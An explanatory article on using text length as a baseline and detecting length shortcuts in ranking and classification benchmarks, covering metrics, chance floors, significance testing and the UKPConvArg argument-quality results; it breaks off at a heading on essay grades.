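# Text length as a baseline and a shortcut in ranking and classification benchmarks

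## What a length baseline is and what it is compared with

In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) ranked 300 synthetic academic CVs for a job vacancy with a trained model, and then by character count alone. The model scored 0.9997 on nDCG, a ranking metric with a maximum of 1, and character count scored 0.994.

A length baseline is a predictor whose only input is the length of the text, in characters, words, sentences or tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model takes as input). Ranking texts by character count is one example. Researchers use length baselines to find out how much of a benchmark's score a system can get from length alone. They usually compare them with a fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained language model trained further on labelled examples of the task. The CV tool is similar to a fine-tuned model, but its language model stays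 frozen and only a logistic regression on top of it is trained on the labels.

### Ranking, classification and fine-tuning

Text ranking means ordering texts by relevance, quality or importance. The most familiar case is search. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) describes the goal as an ordered list of texts from a collection in response to a query, so each query has its own list and score. Other rankings, such as essays ordered by grade, have no query. Text classification gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as "human" or "machine-written".

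The models that do best at ranking and classification are mostly transformers, neural networks that turn a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors, each of which depends on the surrounding tokens. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example in text ranking. It is pretrained by predicting hidden tokens from the words on either side, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning then continues training the pretrained weights on the labelled task.

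For classification, BERT's input starts with a special marker that doesn't represent a word, and the final vector at that position is used as a summary of the whole text. A small added layer converts this vector into one probability per class. Training adjusts the added layer and BERT itself together to lower the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) still uses this method, applying it to BERT and two of its successors with three passes through the training data.

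Ranking needs a score per text. In the simplest design, monoBERT, the query and one candidate text go into the network together, and the summary vector $T$ yields

$$s_i = \mathrm{softmax}(TW + b)_1$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, softmax turns the two resulting numbers into probabilities, and $s_i$ is the probability that text $i$ is relevant to the query. The network scores each candidate on its own, and sorting by $s_i$ gives the ranking. Running a transformer over a whole collection for every query would cost too much, so a cheap keyword formula such as BM25 usually picks the candidates first. *DecisionRank* (2026) compares current models in this way, on BM25's top 100 texts for each query.

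These models receive no explicit word count, but their input can still indicate a text's length. BERT, for example, adds a learned position vector to every token. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, and the simplest way to handle a longer text is to truncate it. The comparisons in *DecisionRank* truncate passages at 128 or 384 tokens, depending on the benchmark. A length baseline that counts the full text may therefore use information that the fine-tuned model never received.

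### The scores

AUROC applies when there are two classes and the method gives each text a number. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. With $P$ the set of positives, $N$ the set of negatives and $s$ the score,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

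where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so a word count can go straight into the formula without training or a threshold. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does this with token counts, as a yardstick for more elaborate signals that a model's answer is unreliable. The direction does have to be right. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tests the direction of every signal in software because a slip would turn 0.72 into 0.28.

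Pairwise accuracy suits data in which annotators compared two texts at a time. It is the share of those pairs in which the method picks the text they preferred, and random guessing scores 0.5. It resembles AUROC but covers only the pairs that annotators judged, rather than every possible positive-negative pair.

Rank correlation compares two complete orderings. Spearman's ρ, the common version, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers ρ as much as the same swap at the top.

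Macro F1 evaluates predicted labels, so a length baseline needs a cut-off to turn lengths into labels. For each class, precision is the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of texts in the class that receive the label. F1 is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, and macro F1 is the unweighted average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On two classes of equal size, a classifier that always predicts the same label has an accuracy of 0.5 and a macro F1 of 0.33.

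nDCG is for graded labels, and it rewards placing high-graded texts near the top. If the text at rank $i$ has grade $rel_i$, then

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}$$

where IDCG is the DCG of the ideal order, with all the highest-graded texts first. A text of grade 3 has a gain of 7 and a text of grade 1 a gain of 1. The discount divides the gain by 1 at the first rank and by about 3.5 at the tenth. Some implementations use the grade itself as the gain, which changes the numbers, and many stop at a fixed rank, so that nDCG@10 covers only the first ten results.

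No term in the DCG sum is negative, and even the worst order gets some gain. A random order can therefore have an nDCG far above zero, depending on the mix of grades and the length of the list, and a score of 0.9 means little unless the random-order score is known. Lin and colleagues also stress that scores cannot be compared across datasets. On the web-search benchmarks in *DecisionRank*, BM25 averages 0.39 on nDCG@10 and a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters averages 0.61. A character count scores 0.994 on a set of CVs, but this does not show that it is a better ranker than either of them.

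### Confounds and shortcuts

A length confound is a difference in text length between classes or grades that makes length a proxy for the property the labels describe. It exists in the dataset whether or not anyone trains a model. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in one dataset but is not what the task is meant to measure. A model uses a shortcut when its decisions depend on that feature.

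*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position rather than shape. It does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the arrangement changes. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set, as in most benchmarks, cannot expose the problem, because position and shape both give the right answers there.

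Training to minimise error favours shortcuts such as length because the error doesn't measure why an answer is correct, so any feature that separates the classes can reduce it. With cross-entropy, a shortcut learned early can also keep the model from learning other features. If a two-class model gives probability $s$ to the positive class and the label $y$ is 1 or 0, the training correction is proportional to $s - y$. Suppose the model has learned to use length, and length alone puts $s$ at 0.98 for a long positive text. Then $s - y$ is only $-0.02$, and the text contributes almost nothing to learning about content. Texts that length gets wrong still produce large corrections, which leave some pressure to learn content. If length predicts every label correctly, there are no such texts and almost no pressure remains.

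How easily a network can extract a feature matters too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this availability and varies it separately from predictivity, which is how strongly the feature is linked to the label. In its experiments, deep networks sometimes preferred the more available feature to the more predictive one, which a statistically optimal classifier would not do. The two properties are hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measured availability increased with the shortcut's correlation with the true label.

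Classifiers do not always rely on text length. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) trained models on four public datasets. The models relied almost entirely on length when the datasets were altered so that the classes' lengths did not overlap, but showed no sign of relying on it when the datasets were left unaltered.

### How length comes to predict labels

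The way a dataset is collected can make its classes differ in length for reasons unrelated to the task, because the classes come from different places or are produced by different means. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) deals with a typical case, a benchmark of human and AI-written answers to the same kinds of question. The AI answers tend to be longer, so a classifier could score well by learning length. To prevent this, the paper pairs each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count. The CV pool's length differences also come from how it was produced, since the language model that wrote the CVs made them longer for stronger candidates without being instructed to.

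The people or programs that judge texts can also make the labels depend on length. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, worked with pairs of short arguments in which annotators had chosen the more convincing one. The annotators' reasons were overwhelmingly that the winner had more detail, facts or reasons, all of which take more words. Automatic metrics can also be biased by length. If a grading program tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are right, length will predict the "wrong" label, and a detector based on length will get credit for matching the grader's mistakes.

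Length is sometimes genuinely linked to quality. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes a classifier that labels an article "featured", the encyclopedia's mark for its best work, if it has more than 1,830 words. The classifier is right 96.46% of the time. Thorough coverage takes space, so part of this link would remain however the articles were collected, though how much is unclear. The review objects that the featured tag is an oversimplified definition of quality and that the accuracy figure does not address causation. The people who award the tag may also like long articles, in which case the label reflects both the real link and their taste.

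### Three questions

A strong length baseline raises three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A length baseline shows how well length predicts the labels in a dataset, without involving a trained model. The result can vary a good deal even within one task. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) tested length alone on ten collections of human and machine-written scientific text and found AUROCs from 0.488, which is about chance, to 0.780.

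Determining whether a model uses length requires evidence about the model itself, either its behaviour when a text's length changes but its content does not, or its score on texts where length points to the wrong label. For surface features in general, Voznyuk and Grabovoy insist on separating what the data contain from what a model uses, and they treat a classifier built on such features as evidence about the data only. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) found that surface statistics could weakly separate genuine from machine-written answer options in a training set, yet a model trained on that set relied on the cue no more than one trained on a paraphrased version. The cue was not length, and training was short with a single run per condition, so the result shows little more than that a model does not always learn to use a cue present in its training data.

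In the CV study, Mohammadi and colleagues generated a second pool in which every CV had the same budget of 700 to 800 words, and a newly trained model still ranked those CVs well. A model of this type can evidently do so without much help from length, but this result doesn't show whether the original model relied on length in the original pool.

Whether a score should take length into account depends on what the score is for, so an experiment can't settle it. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (2024) includes page length in its quality model because otherwise a short, incomplete article with good citations could rate as highly as a featured one. *HalluCXR* (2026) finds that length alone predicts fairly well which AI-written answers about chest X-rays contain invented findings. A hospital could reasonably use length to decide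 which answers to check first, but a researcher testing whether a detector compares the answer with the image has good reason to remove the effect of length.

Four invented exam answers are enough to show the three questions coming apart. The examiner gives one mark per correct point.

| Answer | Correct points | Words | Words after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 400 | 90 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 300 |
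| C | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| D | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Before editing, a word count and a model that finds and counts the correct points both put the answers in the order A, B, C, D. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 1 and a rank correlation of 1, and any other score computed from the order alone would also be the same for both. The model does not use length, even though length predicts the labels perfectly.

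Suppose an editor now cuts the repetition from answer A but keeps all four points. Ranking by word count then puts A last and gets three of the six pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy drops to 0.5 and its rank correlation to −0.2. The model's ranking does not change. If the exam tests knowledge, the model's ranking is the correct one. If the instructions asked for at least 300 words, the edited answer is too short, and only the word-count ranking reflects that fault.

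## How to build a length baseline and score it fairly

A length baseline takes a few lines of code, but small choices in it can change the score. A fair test requires making most of those choices before looking at the test labels.

### Building the baseline

The first choice is the unit of length. Character counts are the easiest to reproduce. Word counts depend on how a program splits the text, which is difficult in languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the part of a language model that cuts text into tokens, so the same essay can have different lengths for different models. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) uses characters in a baseline that checks whether longer arguments still get better ratings even when length is strictly limited.

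The unit of length often matters little. On the pool of synthetic CVs, ranking by number of lines gets an nDCG of 0.992, and ranking by number of characters gets 0.994. The unit matters more when some texts contain long strings without spaces. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) uses successive versions of claims from the debating site Kialo and treats each edited version as better than the one before. About one edit in twelve adds or corrects a link. One of the paper's examples adds a web address of more than 60 characters, which most programs would count as a single word. The version with the link will almost always have more characters, but it can have fewer words if the editor also cut two. Anyone unsure which unit to use can choose one on the training data or report several.

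The next step is to measure every text twice, once in full and once after truncating it to the model's limit. The truncated count shows how much of the length information could have reached the model. The ranker in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (2022) cuts every document at 512 tokens, so it receives all longer documents at the same length. On the CV pool the two counts should be nearly the same, because the tool of Mohammadi and colleagues reads up to 8,000 characters and even the strongest CVs average 6,292. Truncation doesn't necessarily hurt the model. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), a classifier for texts of at least 512 tokens had an F1 of 0.76 whether the limit was 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

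Truncation also produces ties. AUROC gives half credit for a tie, but a ranking has to put one text first, and file order is a bad tie-breaker because it may be related to the grades. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, had this problem with sentences that web readers had highlighted equally often. Their estimate of how strongly a language model favours highlighted sentences was 0.222 when they broke ties in favour of the earliest sentence, but between 0.180 and 0.203 in twelve random tie-breaks. Breaking ties at random several times and averaging the scores is safer.

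The next step is to decide whether longer or shorter texts should rank higher. This direction is a fitted parameter even though it has only two values, and it is set by the sign of the correlation between length and label on the training data. Choosing the better direction on the test set guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5. With 20 positives, 20 negatives and no relation between length and label, the better direction has an average AUROC of about 0.57. If a benchmark has no training split, the researcher can choose the direction by cross-validation or fix it in advance on general grounds.

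For classification, the simplest rule is a single length threshold, found by trying every cut-off on the training data and keeping the one that scores best on the benchmark's metric. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) likewise sets each threshold for its news-article classifiers before scoring the test set, choosing the value that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on a validation set. A threshold chosen this way may not maximise macro F1.

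A single length threshold, like a simple sort by length, assumes that the outcome only rises or only falls with length. In *HalluCXR*, the share of AI answers with errors falls from 59% in the shortest fifth to 35% in the next, then climbs to 97% in the longest. A binned rule can follow such a curve by dividing the training texts into about ten equal groups by length, recording the most common label or average grade in each, and giving each test text the value for its group. It also works with more than two classes, which a single threshold can't separate. With only a few dozen training texts, three or four groups are safer, because ten would mostly fit noise.

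For ranking, the baseline sorts the texts by length, separately for each query or document. It should sort the same candidates as the fine-tuned model, such as the top 100 from BM25, since picking from a larger pool is a different task. The same code should then score both outputs, on the same test split and with the same cut-off rank. For nDCG, both must also use the same gain. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), for example, uses the grade as the gain, keeps each query's score, and averages the scores with equal weight.

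### A worked example and the chance floor

Suppose a document has six paragraphs with grades 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for importance, and lengths of 180, 210, 150, 90, 60 and 40 words. Longer is better, according to the training data. Sorting by length puts the 210-word paragraph first and the 180-word paragraph second, so the grades come out in the order 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0. A fine-tuned model produces the order 3, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. With the grade as the gain, the calculation is:

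| Rank $i$ | Weight $1/\log_2(i+1)$ | Ideal order | Length | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.356 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCG | | 5.193 | 4.780 | 5.062 |
| nDCG | | 1 | 0.920 | 0.975 |

The chance floor is the score that a random order or a constant prediction gets on the same data. For nDCG, it can be calculated without simulation. In a random order, the expected grade at every rank is the average grade, which here is 7/6, and the six rank weights add up to 3.305. The expected DCG is $7/6 \times 3.305 = 3.855$, and dividing by the ideal 5.193 gives 0.742. The worst possible order still scores 0.534.

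De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, a benchmark that ranks genes, correct for the floor with

$$\text{adjusted nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{nDCG} - \mathrm{nDCG}_{\text{rand}}}{1 - \mathrm{nDCG}_{\text{rand}}}$$

which is 0 for a random order and 1 for the ideal one. Length gets 0.69 on this scale and the model 0.90. Length has gained 0.178 over chance and the model 0.232, so length earns about 77% of the model's gain. Dividing the raw scores would have given 94%, because both of them include the 0.742 that an average shuffle gets for nothing.

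Length's share depends on the gain. *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) derives the random score for the exponential gain, $2^{\text{grade}}-1$. With that gain, the six paragraphs give 0.845 for length, 0.673 for a random order and 0.973 for the model. Length's share drops to 57% because its one serious mistake, ranking the grade-2 paragraph above the grade-3 one, now lowers its score more.

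The floor, meaning the score of a random order, varies widely between benchmarks. *Comparing Retrieval Methods for Academic Advisor Discovery* (2026) ranks 768 professors, and a random order has an nDCG@10 of only 0.027, so correcting for it changes almost nothing. Skitalinskaya and colleagues ranked the versions of each Kialo claim, and a random order scored 0.91, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for their best model. That floor is high because most of the lists are very short. If a list has two texts, with grades 1 and 0, the wrong order still scores 0.63 and a random order averages 0.82.

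The floor can also vary within a benchmark. *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Savelka and Ashley, 2021) ranks sentences from court decisions by how well they explain a legal term. Random ranking scored an nDCG@100 of 0.76 for terms with short lists and many useful sentences, and 0.29 for terms with long lists and few useful ones. Its overall average was 0.63, against 0.80 for the best fine-tuned model. When floors differ this much, it is better to adjust each query's score before averaging. The floor also depends on the cut-off. At rank 10 instead of 100, the overall random score was 0.43.

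The same calculation applies to the CV pool, which has 75 CVs in each of four tiers. If the tiers count as grades 0 to 3 and the score covers the whole list, a random order would average about 0.85 with the grade as the gain and 0.80 with the exponential gain. Character count scored 0.994, which is still about 96% of the model's improvement over chance, so the two remain nearly tied on nDCG after accounting for chance. On the second pool, where all CVs had the same word budget, character count scored 0.955 even though its rank correlation with the tiers was only 0.395. Someone who saw only the 0.955 could easily overestimate how well length sorts that pool.

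### Keeping queries apart

nDCG treats each query separately, so sorting by length within queries happens almost automatically. AUROC and rank correlation don't have this protection. It is easy to put all the texts of a benchmark into one pool and calculate a single figure, and length can then score well by recognising which query a text belongs to. Suppose one essay question asks for 800 words and attracts strong students, while another asks for 200 words and attracts weak ones. Length would predict the grades across the two questions even if it had no relation to the grade within either of them.

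Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the arithmetic in a study of whether early signals in a language model's reasoning predict that it will solve a maths problem. If $\lambda$ is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both examples come from the same group (here, the same problem), then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

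With many groups, $\lambda$ is tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs compare answers to different questions, and one measure of a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.799 pooled but only 0.583 within questions. Bulut reconstructed a published predictor and found an AUROC of 0.849 pooled but 0.496, about chance, within problems. At the extreme, a predictor that gives every member of a group the same score has a within-group AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. One such predictor in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) still reaches 0.945 when pooled.

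None of these three studies tests text length, but the equation holds for any score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the order of two methods. A length baseline might therefore beat a model on the pooled score but lose to it on every query. The remedy is to calculate AUROC within each group, leaving out groups that have only one class, and average the results. If the benchmark's official metric is pooled, both the pooled score and the within-group average should be reported for the baseline. A classifier with one threshold for all groups can use the rank of a text's length within its group instead of the length itself.

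### Testing what the model adds

An incremental test shows whether the model adds information beyond length, which separate scores for the two cannot show. It scores length alone, the model alone, and the two together. For classification, the combination can be a logistic regression on the model's score and the length. For ranking, it can be a weighted sum, with the weight chosen on validation queries. The data for fitting the combination should exclude the model's training texts. The model's scores on those texts are unrealistically good, so the regression would give length almost no weight.

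If combining length with the model's score does no better than length alone, the model adds little on this dataset. If the combination does no better than the model alone, length adds nothing, either because the model's score already reflects it or because length is uninformative. If the combination beats both, length and the model's score each contain information that the other lacks.

Skitalinskaya and colleagues found the last of these patterns in the task of picking the better of two versions of a claim, where chance is 50%. Choosing the longer version was right 61.3% of the time. A bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, was right 62.0% of the time, and adding length to it raised the figure to 65.1%. This gain shows that length and the bag-of-words model captured partly different information, even though their separate scores were almost the same.

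Bulut's own experiment is a stricter version of the test. Its baseline used only what is known before the model starts writing, including the problem's difficulty level and its length in characters and words. Bulut then added 15 measurements of the model's early reasoning, having committed in advance to count them as useful only if the 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUROC excluded zero. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. On a second outcome, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78, since useless inputs can make a regression worse on new data. Bulut concludes only that the experiment did not detect a gain, because the first interval includes fairly large gains.

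A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the average difference between the model's score and the baseline's. It starts by subtracting the baseline's score from the model's on each query. It then draws as many queries as the test set has, with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. Pairing matters because some queries are hard for every method, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* uses this method with 300 queries and 10,000 draws. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) also computes a p-value from the same draws, as the share in which the method with the lower average on the full test set scores higher.

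AUROC is calculated over a set of texts, not for each text, so there are no per-text differences to resample. Instead, each draw resamples the texts and recalculates both AUROCs. If the texts come in groups, each draw should resample whole groups. Nakayashiki and Watanabe resampled web domains rather than sentences because sentences from the same site are not independent.

A paired t-test on the per-query differences is a reasonable alternative. Search researchers often prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because nDCG scores are not normally distributed, but *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) argues that the Wilcoxon test is the riskier choice. The t-test needs only the average difference to be roughly normal, which holds with enough queries. The Wilcoxon test needs the differences themselves to be symmetric around their centre, and when they are not, it can indicate a difference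 between two systems with equal averages. Differences between a model and a length baseline could well be asymmetric, with small gains on most queries and large losses on a few.

*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) finds that significance tests have almost no power when there are too few queries, so they miss most real differences. The study of academic advisors had one query and 67 labelled professors, and none of its 15 comparisons between methods was significant after correction for multiple tests. The six-paragraph document is an even smaller sample. Its grades can appear in 180 distinct orders, and 19 of them score at least as well as the order by length, so a random shuffle would match or beat the baseline about one time in ten.

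In classification, having too few positives causes the same problem. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tests ways to detect false answers from small language models. For one of those models, a simple baseline that measures word overlap has an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.723 for the best of the more elaborate detectors. But each AUROC rests on only 5 to 12 correct answers out of 200, and the intervals are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so a statistical tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

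### When the averages tie

Even when a tie is measured precisely, the two methods can differ on most individual items. If length scores 1.0 on one query and 0.6 on another, and the model scores 0.6 and 1.0, both average 0.8. In the Kialo data, accuracies of 61.3% and 62.0% could come from two methods that differ on less than 1% of the pairs or on 77% of them.

When a length baseline and a model have equal average scores, correlating their scores shows whether they also order the items similarly. For ranking, this means calculating Spearman's ρ between length and the model's score within each query, then averaging over queries. A low value means the equal averages come from different orderings. Correlating the per-query nDCG scores also shows whether both methods fail on the same queries. For classification, it is enough to count the items that only the length baseline classifies correctly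 and those that only the model does.

A ranker's scores can correlate highly with length simply because both match the correct ranking. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a cross-encoder, which reads the vacancy and the CV together, and its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with length. Length had a correlation of 0.86 with the tiers, so any ranker that got the tiers right would also have tracked length closely. Among 149 CVs of similar length, the figure fell to 0.54. Calculating the correlation separately within each tier removes most of this effect, but even then a high value doesn't prove that the model relies on length.

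A second metric can also reveal a difference between a tool and the length baseline. The CV tool and character count score almost the same on nDCG, but to find 95% of the relevant candidates, a committee must read 49% of the pile in the tool's order and 64% in order of length. The last relevant CVs are short, so character count ranks them near the bottom.

### The model on the other side

A length baseline can look strong because the model it is compared with is weak. On the Kialo pairs, length scores within a percentage point of the bag-of-words model, but a fine-tuned transformer reaches 76.2% on the same test. If Skitalinskaya and colleagues had compared length only with the bag-of-words model, the benchmark would have seemed to measure little besides length.

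The input can matter as much as the architecture. Savelka and Ashley fine-tuned the same pretrained model with different inputs. It scored 0.72 on nDCG@100 when it received only the sentence to be ranked, and 0.80 when it also received the legal provision that the sentence was supposed to explain. With a chance score of 0.63, the second version's gain over chance is nearly twice the first's. A length baseline at 0.70 would be close to the first version but well below the second.

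Before reporting that length matches a fine-tuned model, it is worth checking that the model fits its training data, scores consistently across several random starts, and comes close to the best published result on the benchmark. The simple baseline needs checking too, because a weak one can exaggerate the model's advantage. Nakayashiki and Watanabe first compared their language model, which scored 0.196 on their measure of agreement with readers, with a simple method that scored 0.030. A better method based on shared words scored 0.098, which reduced the model's advantage from sixfold to twofold.

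## Length as a predictor of human quality ratings of arguments and essays

On a well-known set of online arguments, ranking by length agreed with human judgements slightly better than either of the models that the dataset's creators had trained for the task. In the standard dataset for automated essay grading, the correlation between length and grade is about 0.7. The labels in both datasets are human opinions, so these results may mean that longer texts are better or that length swayed the judges.

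### The UKPConvArg data

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected arguments from two debate websites, createdebate.com and procon.org. They used 16 debates, such as whether physical education should be mandatory in schools, and treated the two sides of each debate as separate topics. They sampled 25 to 35 comments of 10 to 110 words from each of the 32 topics, so one argument could be up to eleven times as long as another.

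Crowd workers compared 16,927 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same topic. Five workers judged each pair, and each had to give a written reason. In one pair about physical education, the first argument has 30 words and mentions a death toll and obesity, while the second is a 16-word jibe about the children of rich parents. Four workers preferred the longer argument, either because it used statistics or discussed health, or because the other was harsh. The fifth called it a tie because neither cited evidence. None of the five mentioned length.

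Habernal and Gurevych turned these judgements into two datasets. For UKPConvArgStrict, they dropped ties, unreliable labels and pairs that created a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That left 11,650 pairs with a clear winner. Both arguments in a pair come from the same topic, so a length baseline cannot score well just by telling topics apart. For UKPConvArgRank, they scored 1,052 arguments by treating each comparison as a link from the winner to the loser and running PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. An argument that often loses collects many links, so a high score means it is unconvincing.

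### Length against the models of 2016 and 2017

Habernal and Gurevych trained two models on the pairs. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, which used about 64,000 hand-designed features covering vocabulary, grammar, readability, sentiment and spelling. The other was a recurrent neural network that read each text word by word in both directions. They tested each model on one topic at a time after training it on the other 31. The SVM picked the more convincing argument in 78.1% of pairs and the recurrent network in 75.7%. The most reliable human worker on each pair did much better in a pilot study, matching the final label 93.5% of the time.

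Potash and colleagues reached 77.3% by always choosing the longer argument, with no training at all. They came to length indirectly. They had been testing metric entropy, which divides the unpredictability of a text's characters by the length of the text:

$$ME(T) = -\frac{1}{\mathrm{len}(T)}\sum_{c} P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of the characters in text $T$ that are $c$. The idea was that well-formed English is less random than bad writing. On the ranking data, the entropy without the division had a Spearman correlation of only 0.227 with the human scores, but metric entropy had 0.422. This gap led them to try length alone, which had 0.425. (They used 1/length, because high scores mark unconvincing arguments.) The SVM had 0.402 and the recurrent network 0.354. On Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, length had 0.353, the SVM 0.351 and the recurrent network 0.270.

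Potash and colleagues also compared the accuracies of length and the SVM on each topic and found a correlation of 0.96. They concluded that most of the SVM's predictive power comes from length. The correlation doesn't establish this, because two methods can have low accuracy on the same topics and still make their mistakes on different pairs.

Their best model clearly beat length, with 82.5%, while a recurrent network that they built for comparison reached only 74.2%, below length. The best model represents each word by a vector, adds up the vectors of an argument without regard to word order, and divides the sum by 100 however many words the argument has. Longer arguments therefore tend to produce larger vectors, which made length easy for the model to use. Its five-point lead over length shows that it must have used something else too.

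Another method from Potash and colleagues may in effect have been a length baseline. It measured how similar an argument was to a set of Wikipedia articles, which they hoped would indicate factual support. Accuracy was 76.3% with 30 articles chosen for their relevance to the debates and 76.4% with about 38,000 random ones, so the content of the articles hardly mattered. Across topics, the method's accuracy correlated with that of length at 0.915. Because it used summed word vectors, a longer argument could seem more similar to any article. They considered this explanation but were not convinced, because a version based on word counts should have the same flaw but followed length much less closely.

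### Fine-tuned transformers on the same data

All of these competing methods predate fine-tuned transformers. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the same pairs, giving it both arguments at once. BERT was right 83% of the time (AUROC 0.89), and choosing the argument with more tokens was right 76% of the time (AUROC 0.78). BERT's lead is moderate, since length alone gets 26 of the 33 percentage points that BERT gains over chance. BERT also barely beat the 82.5% that Potash and colleagues had reached by adding up word vectors.

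Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Convinced?*, instead used a Siamese network, which passes the two arguments through identical copies of one recurrent network so that each gets its own score. They also recalculated the rank correlations within each topic and reported the average, whereas Habernal and Gurevych had pooled the arguments from all topics.

| Method | Pair accuracy | Spearman's ρ, pooled | Spearman's ρ, averaged over topics |
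|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2016) | 0.757 | 0.354 | 0.43 |
| Length | 0.773 | 0.425 | 0.62 |
| SVM (2016) | 0.781 | 0.402 | 0.48 |
| Siamese network (2019) | 0.81 | – | 0.67 |
| Summed word vectors (2017) | 0.825 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned BERT (2019) | 0.83 | – | 0.59 |

The correlation for length is 0.425 when topics are pooled and 0.62 when it is averaged over topics, far above the SVM's 0.48. Pooling lowered the correlation here, although it often makes a length baseline look better. The likely reason is that PageRank ran on a separate graph for each topic, so scores from different topics are not on the same scale.

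BERT's 0.59 is also below the 0.62 for length, but Toledo and colleagues may have averaged slightly differently, so the two are best treated as equal. BERT scores higher on Pearson's r (0.49 to 0.33), which depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

BERT did worse in a later test. In *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) trained it on 60% of the topics in the ranking data and measured a Pearson correlation of 0.19 on unseen topics. Training on a different collection of about 30,000 arguments raised this to 0.26. Both figures are lower than the 0.33 to 0.35 that others found for length, although the test splits differ. The ranking data probably contain too few arguments to train BERT well, since 60% of 1,052 is about 630, while a length baseline needs data only to determine whether longer arguments are rated higher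 or lower. BERT is also old and small by current standards, so these results do not show how far a current model would outperform length.

Gleize and colleagues sorted the pairs by the workers' written reasons and compared the error rates of their network and the length baseline. The network did better when workers had objected to an argument's language, called it off-topic or dismissed it as mere opinion. The length baseline did better when the reason was that one argument had more details and examples, or that the other lacked support. The network also made 57% more errors than the baseline when workers had praised an argument for being balanced, but such pairs are only 3% of the data. IBM researchers, including both of these 2019 teams, later built argument datasets that restrict length.

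### Essay grades

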